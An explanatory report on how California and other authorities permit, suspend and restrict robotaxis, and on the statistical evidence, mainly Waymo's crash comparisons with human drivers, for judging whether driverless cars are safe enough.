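# Robotaxi permit suspensions and what they teach about deploying autonomous AI agents

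## Who lets a car drive without a human, and who can stop it?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with no human driver in the car. Passengers order one through a phone app. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, was making more than a million robotaxi trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

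Public authorities have several times allowed driverless cars on incomplete evidence and later withdrawn some of that permission. California did this with Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in 2023, and with Waymo in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. China paused new robotaxi permits in 2026. These cases are an unusually public record of what happens when software operates among strangers under a permit that authorities can withdraw. Developers of general-purpose AI agents (systems that carry out many kinds of multi-step task with software tools and little supervision) must similarly decide how much to let agents do, what evidence to require first, and how to withdraw permission.

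### What the software does, and where

The driver in a robotaxi is an *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that do the whole task of driving within set conditions. Cameras, radar and laser rangefinders measure what is around the car. Software sorts those readings into objects (a cyclist, a cone, a parked van), estimates where each will go next, picks a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering and brakes, repeating the cycle many times a second. Regulators call this work the dynamic driving task. *Express Terms* (2026), a January 2026 draft of new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines the task to include steering, speed control, watching the road, responding to objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

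Driver-assistance systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise also steer and brake, but a person at the wheel has to keep supervising and remains the driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and driver assistance goes no higher than level 2. At level 3, the system does the whole driving task, but a human must take over on request. At level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system handles its own failures within a limited territory. Level 5 has no such limit. California's permits apply from level 3 upwards. A company cannot avoid them by describing its product as less automated than it is, because the DMV may consider demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press coverage when classifying a car.

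An *operational design domain* is the set of roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather for which the maker designed the system. Part of it appears on the permit as a shaded map. Waymo has filed one for Northern California that uses a lighter shade for the territory the DMV added on 21 November 2025. Before that date, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, the company could run its cars in the north only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in the south mainly within the city of Los Angeles.

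The domain is an engineering description of what the car can handle and, once it is on a permit, also a legal limit on where the car may go. According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), a company with a driverless testing permit must return to the DMV to add a type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour or change its hours. The fee is $70, compared with $3,600 for the permit, but the DMV also carries out a substantive review of any change of domain. Officials can later restrict the car by narrowing the domain.

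When a component fails or the car reaches the edge of its domain, the system must respond, usually by bringing the car to a *minimal risk condition*. The DMV's older wording was a "low-risk operating condition". The 2026 draft replaced this with a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The term "minimal risk" is a little misleading, because stopping doesn't have to be the least risky option to meet that definition. A car that halts in a live traffic lane can meet it, even if it blocks a fire engine or other traffic behind it.

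People remain involved at every stage. In early testing, a *safety driver* sits at the wheel. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the job as monitoring the surroundings, the car's steering and braking, and the automated driving system's responses, while staying ready to take over immediately. Once the safety driver is gone, staff elsewhere provide *remote assistance*. A remote assistant can suggest a way around a blocked street or tell the system to stop, but does not steer. A *remote driver* steers and brakes from a distance in real time, which California now treats as a separate job. Its older rules used "remote operator" for both roles, so it was hard to tell from the title how much of the driving a human was doing.

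### The federal agency approves nothing in advance

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicle safety, while the states have regulated drivers and handled licences, traffic law and insurance. That division works as long as the driver and the vehicle are separate. An automated driving system is both vehicle equipment and the driver, so both levels of government can claim authority over it.

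The federal regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It writes safety standards, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. Unlike in the European system, the agency does not test a new model before it can be sold. The existing standards cover things like brakes and airbags, but not how well software drives. That may change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes the Trump administration's work on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. For now, a company that adds its sensors and software to an ordinary compliant car can meet the federal standards without showing regulators that the software drives safely.

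A vehicle that doesn't meet the standards, for instance because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox obtained one in the summer of 2026. According to Techdirt, NHTSA has opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab taxis in Austin, Texas, after Tesla declined to go through the exemption process. Techdirt is a technology blog that is openly hostile to Tesla's chief executive, but it links to more sober reporting on this point.

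NHTSA has also encouraged companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments for nearly a decade. The law firm Covington, in a note to clients on California's rules, observes that the agency neither approves these documents nor comments on them, and that companies have tended to send high-level descriptions of their products. A published self-assessment therefore doesn't show that a federal official found the car safe.

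NHTSA's main powers apply after a car is on the road. It collects crash reports under a Standing General Order issued in 2021, and it can investigate suspected defects and oversee recalls. In a *recall*, a company formally reports that a vehicle has a safety defect and commits to fixing it. For robotaxis, the fix is usually a software update rather than a garage repair. When Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer now operating in China, recalled three cars after a crash in 2021, it had already corrected the faulty code, and NHTSA accepted the correction as a sufficient remedy. A recall like this can be over before the public hears about it. It also doesn't affect a company's permission to run a taxi service, because NHTSA doesn't issue operating permits and so can't withdraw them.

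### California's permits

California's legislature authorised testing on public roads in 2012. The DMV's first rules, in 2014, covered cars with a test driver, and a second set, effective in April 2018, allowed cars without one. A company could then apply for three permits: one to test with a driver, one to test without a driver, and one for deployment. Members of the public could ride in a test car for free, but the company needed a deployment permit to charge them.

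According to the Assembly paper, 36 companies held a permit for testing with a driver in June 2026, down from a peak of 58. Six companies had at some point received a permit for driverless testing, and three had received one for driverless deployment.

Under the 2018 rules, an applicant had to describe its operational design domain, meet industry standards on cyber-attacks, give the police a plan for dealing with its cars, and notify local authorities of where and when it would test. For deployment, it also had to certify that its vehicles could obey the rules of the road. The company made this certification itself, and it did not have to complete a minimum mileage between one permit and the next. In principle the permits were a form of staged deployment, in which each step allows more exposure or less supervision once specified evidence has been provided. But the 2018 rules mostly did not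 specify what evidence was needed.

The DMV filled some of that gap in April 2026, when it began to require mileage at each stage and a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The department still has to judge whether a system is safe enough. Its officials have acknowledged that no overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems, and the law firm Covington notes that the rules depend on "unreasonable risk" without defining it. Covington also suggests that some of California's new design requirements, such as an outside signal that the system is engaged, may intrude on NHTSA's authority and be open to challenge for that reason.

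To run a taxi business, a robotaxi company with a DMV deployment permit also needs a license from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers. In November 2025, for example, Waymo had the DMV's approval for a wider area but still needed the CPUC's before it could open in San Diego. As part of its review, the CPUC looks at passenger safety plans. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), CPUC staff approved an updated plan for a larger territory and a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already cleared.

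Cities have the least power over robotaxis. San Francisco officials have to deal with the streets the cars block, but they can't issue or withdraw a robotaxi permit. When the city's transportation authority objected to Waymo's expansion in January 2023, after a run of emergency calls about stalled and erratic cars, it had to write to the CPUC and ask it to refuse.

### Suspend or revoke

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV's only formal sanctions were to *suspend* a permit, which halts it until the company meets certain conditions, or *revoke* it, which ends it. The DMV could not impose a *restriction*, which keeps the permit in force but limits what it allows, such as by reducing the number of cars or banning driving at night.

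The DMV ordinarily gave a company written notice before suspending or revoking its permit. Under the California Code of Regulations, the notice period was 15 days for a testing permit (*Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit*) and 30 days for a deployment permit (*Suspension or Revocation of Permit*). In an emergency the DMV could act at once. For testing permits, immediate action was mandatory. If public safety required immediate suspension, the department "shall" suspend or revoke the permit, which left officials no formal middle course.

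The California DMV used the emergency route against Cruise on 24 October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but left in place its permit for testing with a safety driver. Because California issues permits by stage, the DMV could move a company back to an earlier stage without stopping all its testing.

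Any milder measure needed the company's consent. Two months earlier, the DMV had got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. According to the Assembly paper, the DMV used its powers sparingly and had taken formal action against only two manufacturers. That may be because it had only heavy sanctions, but it may also be because few companies had given it cause to act.

The April 2026 rules gave the California DMV new powers, including the ability to limit a fleet's size, location, speed and operation in certain weather, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By November the DMV had restricted Waymo after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. The order barred Waymo from freeways under both its deployment and driverless testing permits,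 according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), but let the rest of the service continue.

Official writers, like journalists, confuse "suspended" with "revoked". The Assembly paper describes the DMV as "revoking" Cruise's permit in one passage and suspending it in another. The DMV's own statement, which is the better authority, describes a suspension with a route to reinstatement. Cruise never completed that route. The paper also quotes a research report saying that the department "revoked" Pony.ai's permit in 2021, though news reports at the time described a suspension. The difference matters when judging what a regulator intended, because a suspension leaves open the possibility that the company will fix the problem and return.

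### Lighter rules, and China's

Most states require less than California. Carrier Atlas, a trucking site, rates California's approach as more prescriptive than that of at least 26 others. In Arizona, a company that wants to run driverless cars must certify that they comply with federal standards and traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition. It must also supply a plan for the police, but no official has to approve a safety case first. Texas took a similar approach until a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, introduced a state authorisation for commercial driverless service. Companies obtain it largely by attesting to their own compliance, but the state can suspend, revoke or restrict it. Driverless trucks are adding to the pressure for rules. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as the technology moves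 from testing to deployment.

A state that lets companies in easily can still stop them quickly. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in 2018, about a week after one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian. A strict state's order can also affect where cars drive in other states. After California's freeway restriction, Waymo chose to take its cars off freeways in the rest of the country too (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

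China's system is closer to California's in that companies advance from one permission to the next, typically starting with a safety driver at the wheel and removing that person in steps. City authorities do much of the permitting within a framework that national ministries set, so a company may have full driverless service in one city and only supervised testing in another. Because the framework is national, a stop can also apply to the whole industry instead of a single firm, as in the 2026 pause on new permits.

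In none of the five cases below did the authorities begin with a revocation.

| Case | What triggered the action | Who acted | What the action stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | A test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona | Arizona's governor | Suspension of Uber's testing in the state | Uber closed its Arizona programme and later sold the unit |
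| Pony.ai, 2021 | A test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign | DMV | Suspension of driverless testing | Permission to test with a safety driver by late 2022; the company later left California |
| Cruise, 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian; the DMV also found misrepresentation | DMV | Suspension of the deployment and driverless testing permits | Cruise never regained them, and General Motors ended the service |
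| China, 2026 | Robotaxis stopped in traffic en masse | Chinese authorities | Pause on new robotaxi permits | Unclear |
| Waymo, 2026 | Cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones | DMV | Restriction: no driverless freeway driving in California | No report of its lifting by early December 2026 |

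## What evidence can show that a driverless car is safe enough?

A regulator has to decide on a driverless permit before the car has driven far without a human, because the company needs the permit to drive those miles. Serious crashes are also rare. About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a small test fleet can run for years without a death even if its software is a good deal worse than a human driver. According to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, Google's self-driving project (later Waymo) had driven about 1.3 million miles with the software in control by the end of 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. An average human driver would almost certainly have covered the same distance without a death too.

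### What a clean record proves

If a car drives *n* miles without a serious event, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of such events is about 3/*n* per mile, assuming the events are independent. At a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without an event is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so *r* is about 3/*n*.

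This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so a car with a short, perfect record may be excellent, but nobody can tell yet. The calculation also assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same throughout, and that future miles will resemble past ones. Robotaxi companies frequently update their software and expand into new areas, so real records are somewhat weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

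Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to calculate how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it matches human drivers on deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the fleet would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

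That is the best case, since one death raises the ceiling from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and a second to 6.3/*n*. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting a ceiling, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, objects that such forecasts rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. I don't think the objection matters much here, because 96 events are enough for the approximation and the 275 million figure doesn't use it.

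Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that a driverless car's death rate is acceptably low. But injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough that a few million miles without any would be informative.

California now requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before an ordinary-sized car can move to the next permit. Completing those miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above 60 per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts the human rate of police-reported crashes in Waymo's cities at about 4 per million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 13% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash. The safety driver further weakens the evidence by preventing some crashes that the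 software would have caused. The requirement can therefore catch a grossly unready system, but it can't show that a car drives as well as a person.

Even tens of millions of miles are too few to show whether driverless cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, average human driving over the same distance would result in between 0.7 and 0.9 deaths, and slightly fewer fatal crashes, because some crashes kill more than one person. The chance of no deaths over that distance would be roughly 42% to 51%.

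Waiting for better evidence could lead to more deaths if the cars really are safer than human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that releasing the cars early could let them improve sooner and save more lives overall. It also warned that public backlash after a crash by an immature car could stop the industry. Both effects depend on how the public and the companies behave after a crash, which regulators can't predict from the number of miles driven.

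### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo has now driven enough driverless miles for useful comparisons of injury rates. It is the only US robotaxi operator that publishes its mileage in enough detail for outsiders to calculate crash rates, so the evidence below applies only to Waymo.

Waymo's researchers have published a series of comparisons with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found that, over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. ("RO" stands for rider-only, which means nobody sits in the driver's seat.) *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025), the newest paper in the series, covers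 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of them, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles using insurance claims instead of crash reports. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues) counted third-party liability claims over 25.3 million miles. People file these claims when they hold the vehicle's side responsible for harm, so the claims reflect fault more closely than a count of all collisions does.

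Waymo's latest company figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. They count crashes regardless of fault. The table's intervals for Waymo's own figures come from a standard Poisson calculation on its crash counts. The real uncertainty is wider because this calculation treats the human benchmark as exact.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% interval |
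|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | Police-reported crashes on surface streets, weighted to where Waymo drives | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Same | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Same | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Same | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | Same, raised to allow for unreported crashes | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
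| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Crash that a reasonable person would report to police | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% fewer | 60% to 75% fewer |
| Same | 50 million | Non-fatal injury | Same | 81% fewer | 68% to 89% fewer |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | All insured drivers; drivers of 2018–2021 models | 88% fewer; 86% fewer | Statistically significant |
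| Same | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | Same | 92% fewer; 90% fewer | Statistically significant |

The serious-injury figure depends on a very small count. Waymo had about 3 such crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58, so two or three more would noticeably change the percentage. The figure for all injuries is much more reliable because the counts are larger, at about 183 crashes against a predicted 1,024.

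Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically meaningful result. A rough calculation supports that. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. By June 2026, companies had reported two deaths to NHTSA in crashes of automated vehicles. If both crashes involved Waymo cars, the upper limit on Waymo's rate would be about 2.3 per 100 million miles (6.3 divided by 271.3 million), just above the human figure. Waymo's true rate may well be far lower, but the company has only now driven enough miles for a comparison of deaths to start being informative.

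### Testing the comparison

Competent studies can use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, but geography probably accounts for more of it. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's method better matches where its cars drive, but it involves more modelling. Waymo finds a 90% reduction in injury crashes in the city, while the IIHS rates imply a reduction of about 76%, and only 35% for police-reportable crashes of all kinds.

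Comparisons can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure instead of the 3.3 figure makes the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

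The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, calls that average much too low a bar for driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues say more mildly that having fewer crashes than humans does not make a car "safe", and that it is reasonable to ask how well a human *could* drive. Waymo responds that its public figures measure the effect of replacing the driving that happens now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in about 41% of fatal crashes. A stricter standard that cut Waymo's serious-injury benchmark by that much would shrink the company's advantage but still leave a reduction of about 91%.

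Professional drivers might be a fairer standard for a taxi, but the data on them are poor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared several estimates for San Francisco and put Uber drivers at roughly 15 crashes per million miles. Two academic estimates of human crash rates, prepared for Cruise, were more than twice as high. A company could look better or worse than a human ride-hail driver depending on which estimate it chose.

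**Unreported crashes.** Robotaxi companies have to report even minor contact, and their cars record it, but human drivers often leave without reporting a crash. The federal government estimates that about 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of property-damage crashes are never reported to police. Waymo raises its any-injury benchmark to account for this, though it acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. Even without the adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

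The IIHS researchers read the company reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident, setting aside the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its door. They decided that a reasonable person would have called about 159 of the 736 crashes across all operators, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver. The judgement is subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. To me, the best reason to believe the general result is that this quite different method also produced a large reduction.

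Waymo's comparison covers surface streets only. The company has said its freeway mileage is too small to analyse separately, so the figures above aren't evidence for or against allowing its cars on freeways. Even on city streets, the comparison doesn't fully match Waymo's driving conditions with those of human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, and its cities get little snow.

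Robotaxi crashes can look less severe than human drivers' crashes partly because some robotaxis have nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined this effect across all US operators, using a language model to classify the crash reports. About 66% of comparable human crashes involved an injury, against 28% of driverless ones. The driverless share rose to 44% when someone was aboard, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

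Jang compared what happens once a crash has occurred, so this doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's advantage in crash *rates* disappears. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes, which is a good argument that empty seats explain only a modest part of the result. Having fewer people at risk still benefits the public, unless empty cars add enough traffic to cancel the benefit.

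Many versions of Waymo's software drove the 271.3 million miles. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and it says that recent miles dominate. More than a third of the miles do come from the first half of 2026, since *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring robotaxis in unfamiliar conditions, gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million.

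A safety record pooled across software versions can't rule out a bad update. Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries is 0.21 per million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that it beats that rate. The whole fleet would need nearly four weeks to drive that far at its early 2026 pace. Until then, most of the evidence for the new version has to come from tests done before its release.

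Waymo employees wrote the Kusano papers and co-wrote the Swiss Re study. The company publishes its data for others to check, and its crash reports go to a federal regulator that can investigate omissions. The IIHS study is a valuable outside test, but it relies on Waymo's mileage data, and two of its authors had previously worked with Waymo researchers on guidelines for such comparisons.

The written accounts of crashes also come from the operators. Federal contact data showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 of the crashes that Jang checked. The language model, working from the companies' descriptions, classified it that way in only 7 of those 26. Jang used the contact data for the main analysis of rear-end crashes and still found that automated cars were rarely the striking vehicle.

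I think the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have had substantially fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase the 82% reduction, and none of these objections implies an error near that size. The evidence is much weaker for deaths, freeways, new cities and the latest software. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey similarly called the cars safer "on a limited scale" and said the federal data were too poor to continuously monitor a large expansion.

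### How a company decides that a version is ready

Crash statistics for a new software version only become available after its release, so a company needs other evidence to approve it. Developers generally start with simulation. They replay recorded drives with the new software in control, then vary the speeds, distances and behaviour of the other road users. This lets them repeat a rare encounter thousands of times. But simulated people behave as the engineers expect, and a replayed cyclist won't react to a car that now brakes earlier unless someone has modelled the reaction.

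On closed courses, engineers can set up encounters that would be dangerous on a street and check how the real sensors and brakes perform. Testing then moves to public roads in stages, like those of the permits, and each stage exposes the software to situations that the previous one lacked.

For each new version, Waymo assesses the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operations that support it. Staff break down the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria and compare test results with those criteria. A release candidate must then meet the company's approval guidelines. The broader safety case describes the system, how Waymo tested it and what the tests found, and explains why the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Waymo says it also uses the safety case for an independent analysis of whether this approval process is appropriate. Crash data from the road then provide a check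 on the whole method.

Waymo judges collision avoidance partly against a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the developing conflict. This is a higher standard than the average driver, which Waymo uses in its public statistics. In another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

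The Chandler result is encouraging about drunkenness, speeding and inattention, which cause many deaths when humans drive and which the software mostly lacks. It is weaker evidence about mistakes that only software would make. Crashes by human drivers include no examples of a car misreading its own sensors, so engineers have to imagine those failures or wait for them to happen.

Waymo's public summary of its process describes acceptance criteria but doesn't give the values a release must reach, so readers can't tell how close a given release came to failing. A regulator who wants to know has to ask for the evidence behind the safety case and have staff who can judge it.

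### A good average can hide a repeatable failure

Suppose a robotaxi meets a certain situation once every 10 million miles, and its software gets it wrong and injures someone every time. Over 271.3 million miles, this would add about 27 injury crashes to Waymo's 183. The reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to just under 80%, which is well within the statistical uncertainty. The average can therefore look excellent even if the software fails every time in a rare situation.

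Cars running the same version of the software share its flaws, so once engineers understand a failure, they can often predict which cars will repeat it and where. A single crash is therefore more informative than it would be for a human driver, because it may reveal a defect in the whole fleet.

The industry and its critics often argue about different questions. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of US state highway safety offices, responded to the IIHS study by saying that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video or isolated incident. His advice is sensible for judging whether robotaxis are safer than people overall, but bad for deciding whether a particular crash will happen again.

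*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes how Cruise's leaders kept its cars running after the October 2023 crash by pointing to the cars' overall safety record and calling the event an extremely rare "edge case". Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, replies that a pedestrian being thrown into another lane by a collision is quite foreseeable. Even an accurate overall record would not have shown that the software could handle another such collision.

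Waymo accepts part of this argument, saying that a statistical reduction in crashes does not establish that its system is "safe enough". It relies on its safety case for that claim. Its public comparison also covers only collisions, so a car that delays a fire engine without hitting anything does not add to the injury count, even if the delay is serious.

A regulator looking at one kind of failure therefore needs to count encounters with the relevant situation instead of miles. For Waymo's construction-zone errors, that means counting the construction zones the cars have entered since the fix. The 3/*n* rule works for encounters as it does for miles. If the cars drive through 300 construction zones without an error, the regulator can exclude a failure rate above about 1 in 100. To exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000, the cars would have to drive through about 3,000 without an error, and the zones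 would have to resemble the ones where the cars failed.

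## Why did California let Cruise and Waymo expand in August 2023?

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, at any hour. The commissioners knew that the cars sometimes stopped in the street and blocked fire engines, but they had no reliable count of how often. In the CPUC's press release that day (CPUC, 2023), Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted in favour, acknowledged that the data needed to compare the cars with human drivers did not exist yet.

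Most of the driving was already legal, so the California Public Utilities Commission's vote mainly let the companies charge fares, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) explains. The DMV had approved Cruise's cars for all of San Francisco at all hours. Cruise could give free driverless rides on those terms, but it could charge for them only in part of the city and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo could also give free driverless rides across the city, but it could charge only with a safety driver in the car.

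Fares mattered because a company has little reason to run a large fleet for free. When the CPUC first let Cruise charge for driverless rides, in June 2022, the permit covered 30 cars on selected streets. By August 2023 Cruise was running about 300 cars at night and 100 by day, and its chief executive had told investors that San Francisco could handle several thousand, according to Mission Local (2023). The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's application, set no limit on fleet size, so San Francisco's officials had good reason to treat the vote as a decision about how many cars Cruise could run.

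### The companies' crash figures

Cruise's main evidence was a comparison of its first million driverless miles, completed in February 2023, with driving by human ride-hail drivers. Cruise (2023) reported 36 collisions, one with a reported injury. It calculated that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than the human drivers, 92% fewer as the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

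Cruise sensibly based its benchmark on local driving rather than national crash statistics. It worked with the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech to study 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. Those drivers had a collision more often than once every 20,000 miles. Cruise's sensors can register the tap of a hand, so its analysts tried to count only contacts that the equipment in the human-driven cars would also have detected.

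Outsiders couldn't check the 54% before the vote because Cruise's post gave the human collision rate only as that rough bound. Cruise (2023) released the underlying study on 27 September, nearly seven weeks after the commissioners voted. Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* gave revised estimates of 65%, 94% and 74%, which were slightly better for the company, so the first figures don't look inflated by comparison. But Cruise's own staff had decided which party contributed more to each collision.

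One injury crash in a million miles is also weak evidence, since the true rate could have been as high as about 4.7 per million. Later benchmarks for human drivers in San Francisco range from 1.27 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Cruise's rate was well below the higher benchmark, but its cars could have been more than three times as dangerous as human drivers if the lower one is right. Cruise also had three times as many cars out at night as by day, and it didn't say in its post whether it had matched the human trips for time of day.

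Like Waymo's later comparison, Cruise's counted only collisions, so blocked streets and fire stations didn't affect it.

Waymo's crash record was similar. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions and presented that count as a fair comparison with human drivers' records. A journalist's review of both companies' crash reports, carried by Newsio (2023) in September, found 102 driverless crashes in roughly 6 million miles. Most happened at low speed, and a large majority appeared to be the other driver's fault. Both companies' public crash records therefore looked respectable in the summer of 2023, although they were too short to support firm conclusions.

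### How often did the cars block the street?

San Francisco's transport agencies objected to Cruise's application in early 2023. They asked the CPUC to define measures of readiness and publish each company's results for 30 days before any expansion. Until then, they wanted the CPUC to keep paid driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to limit fleet growth to fixed steps.

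The CPUC postponed the vote in June and again in July, as police and firefighters complained about the cars, according to SFist's *Cops Firefighters and of Course Tax Drivers Tee Off* (2023). Three days before the vote, it held a hearing on emergency response. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) presented the city's case. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson described cars that had stopped outside fire stations, forcing dispatchers to send an engine from further away. Other cars had driven into emergency scenes. Crews had sometimes spent 30 minutes minding one car, and a fire can double in size in one minute.

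The CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023) records the companies' counts from the same afternoon. Together with the city's counts, they provide at least five different figures for how often things went wrong.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Unplanned stops that people reported by calling 911 | 29 May to 31 December 2022 | 92 |
| San Francisco | All reported incidents, including erratic driving and illegal moves | From the launch of driverless service to August 2023 | Almost 600 |
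| Fire Department | Written reports of interference with its work | 2023, to 7 August | 55 |
| Cruise | Stuck cars that its field staff had to attend | 1 January to 18 July 2023 | 177 |
| Waymo | Stuck cars that someone had to retrieve, on public passenger trips only | January to June 2023 | 58 |

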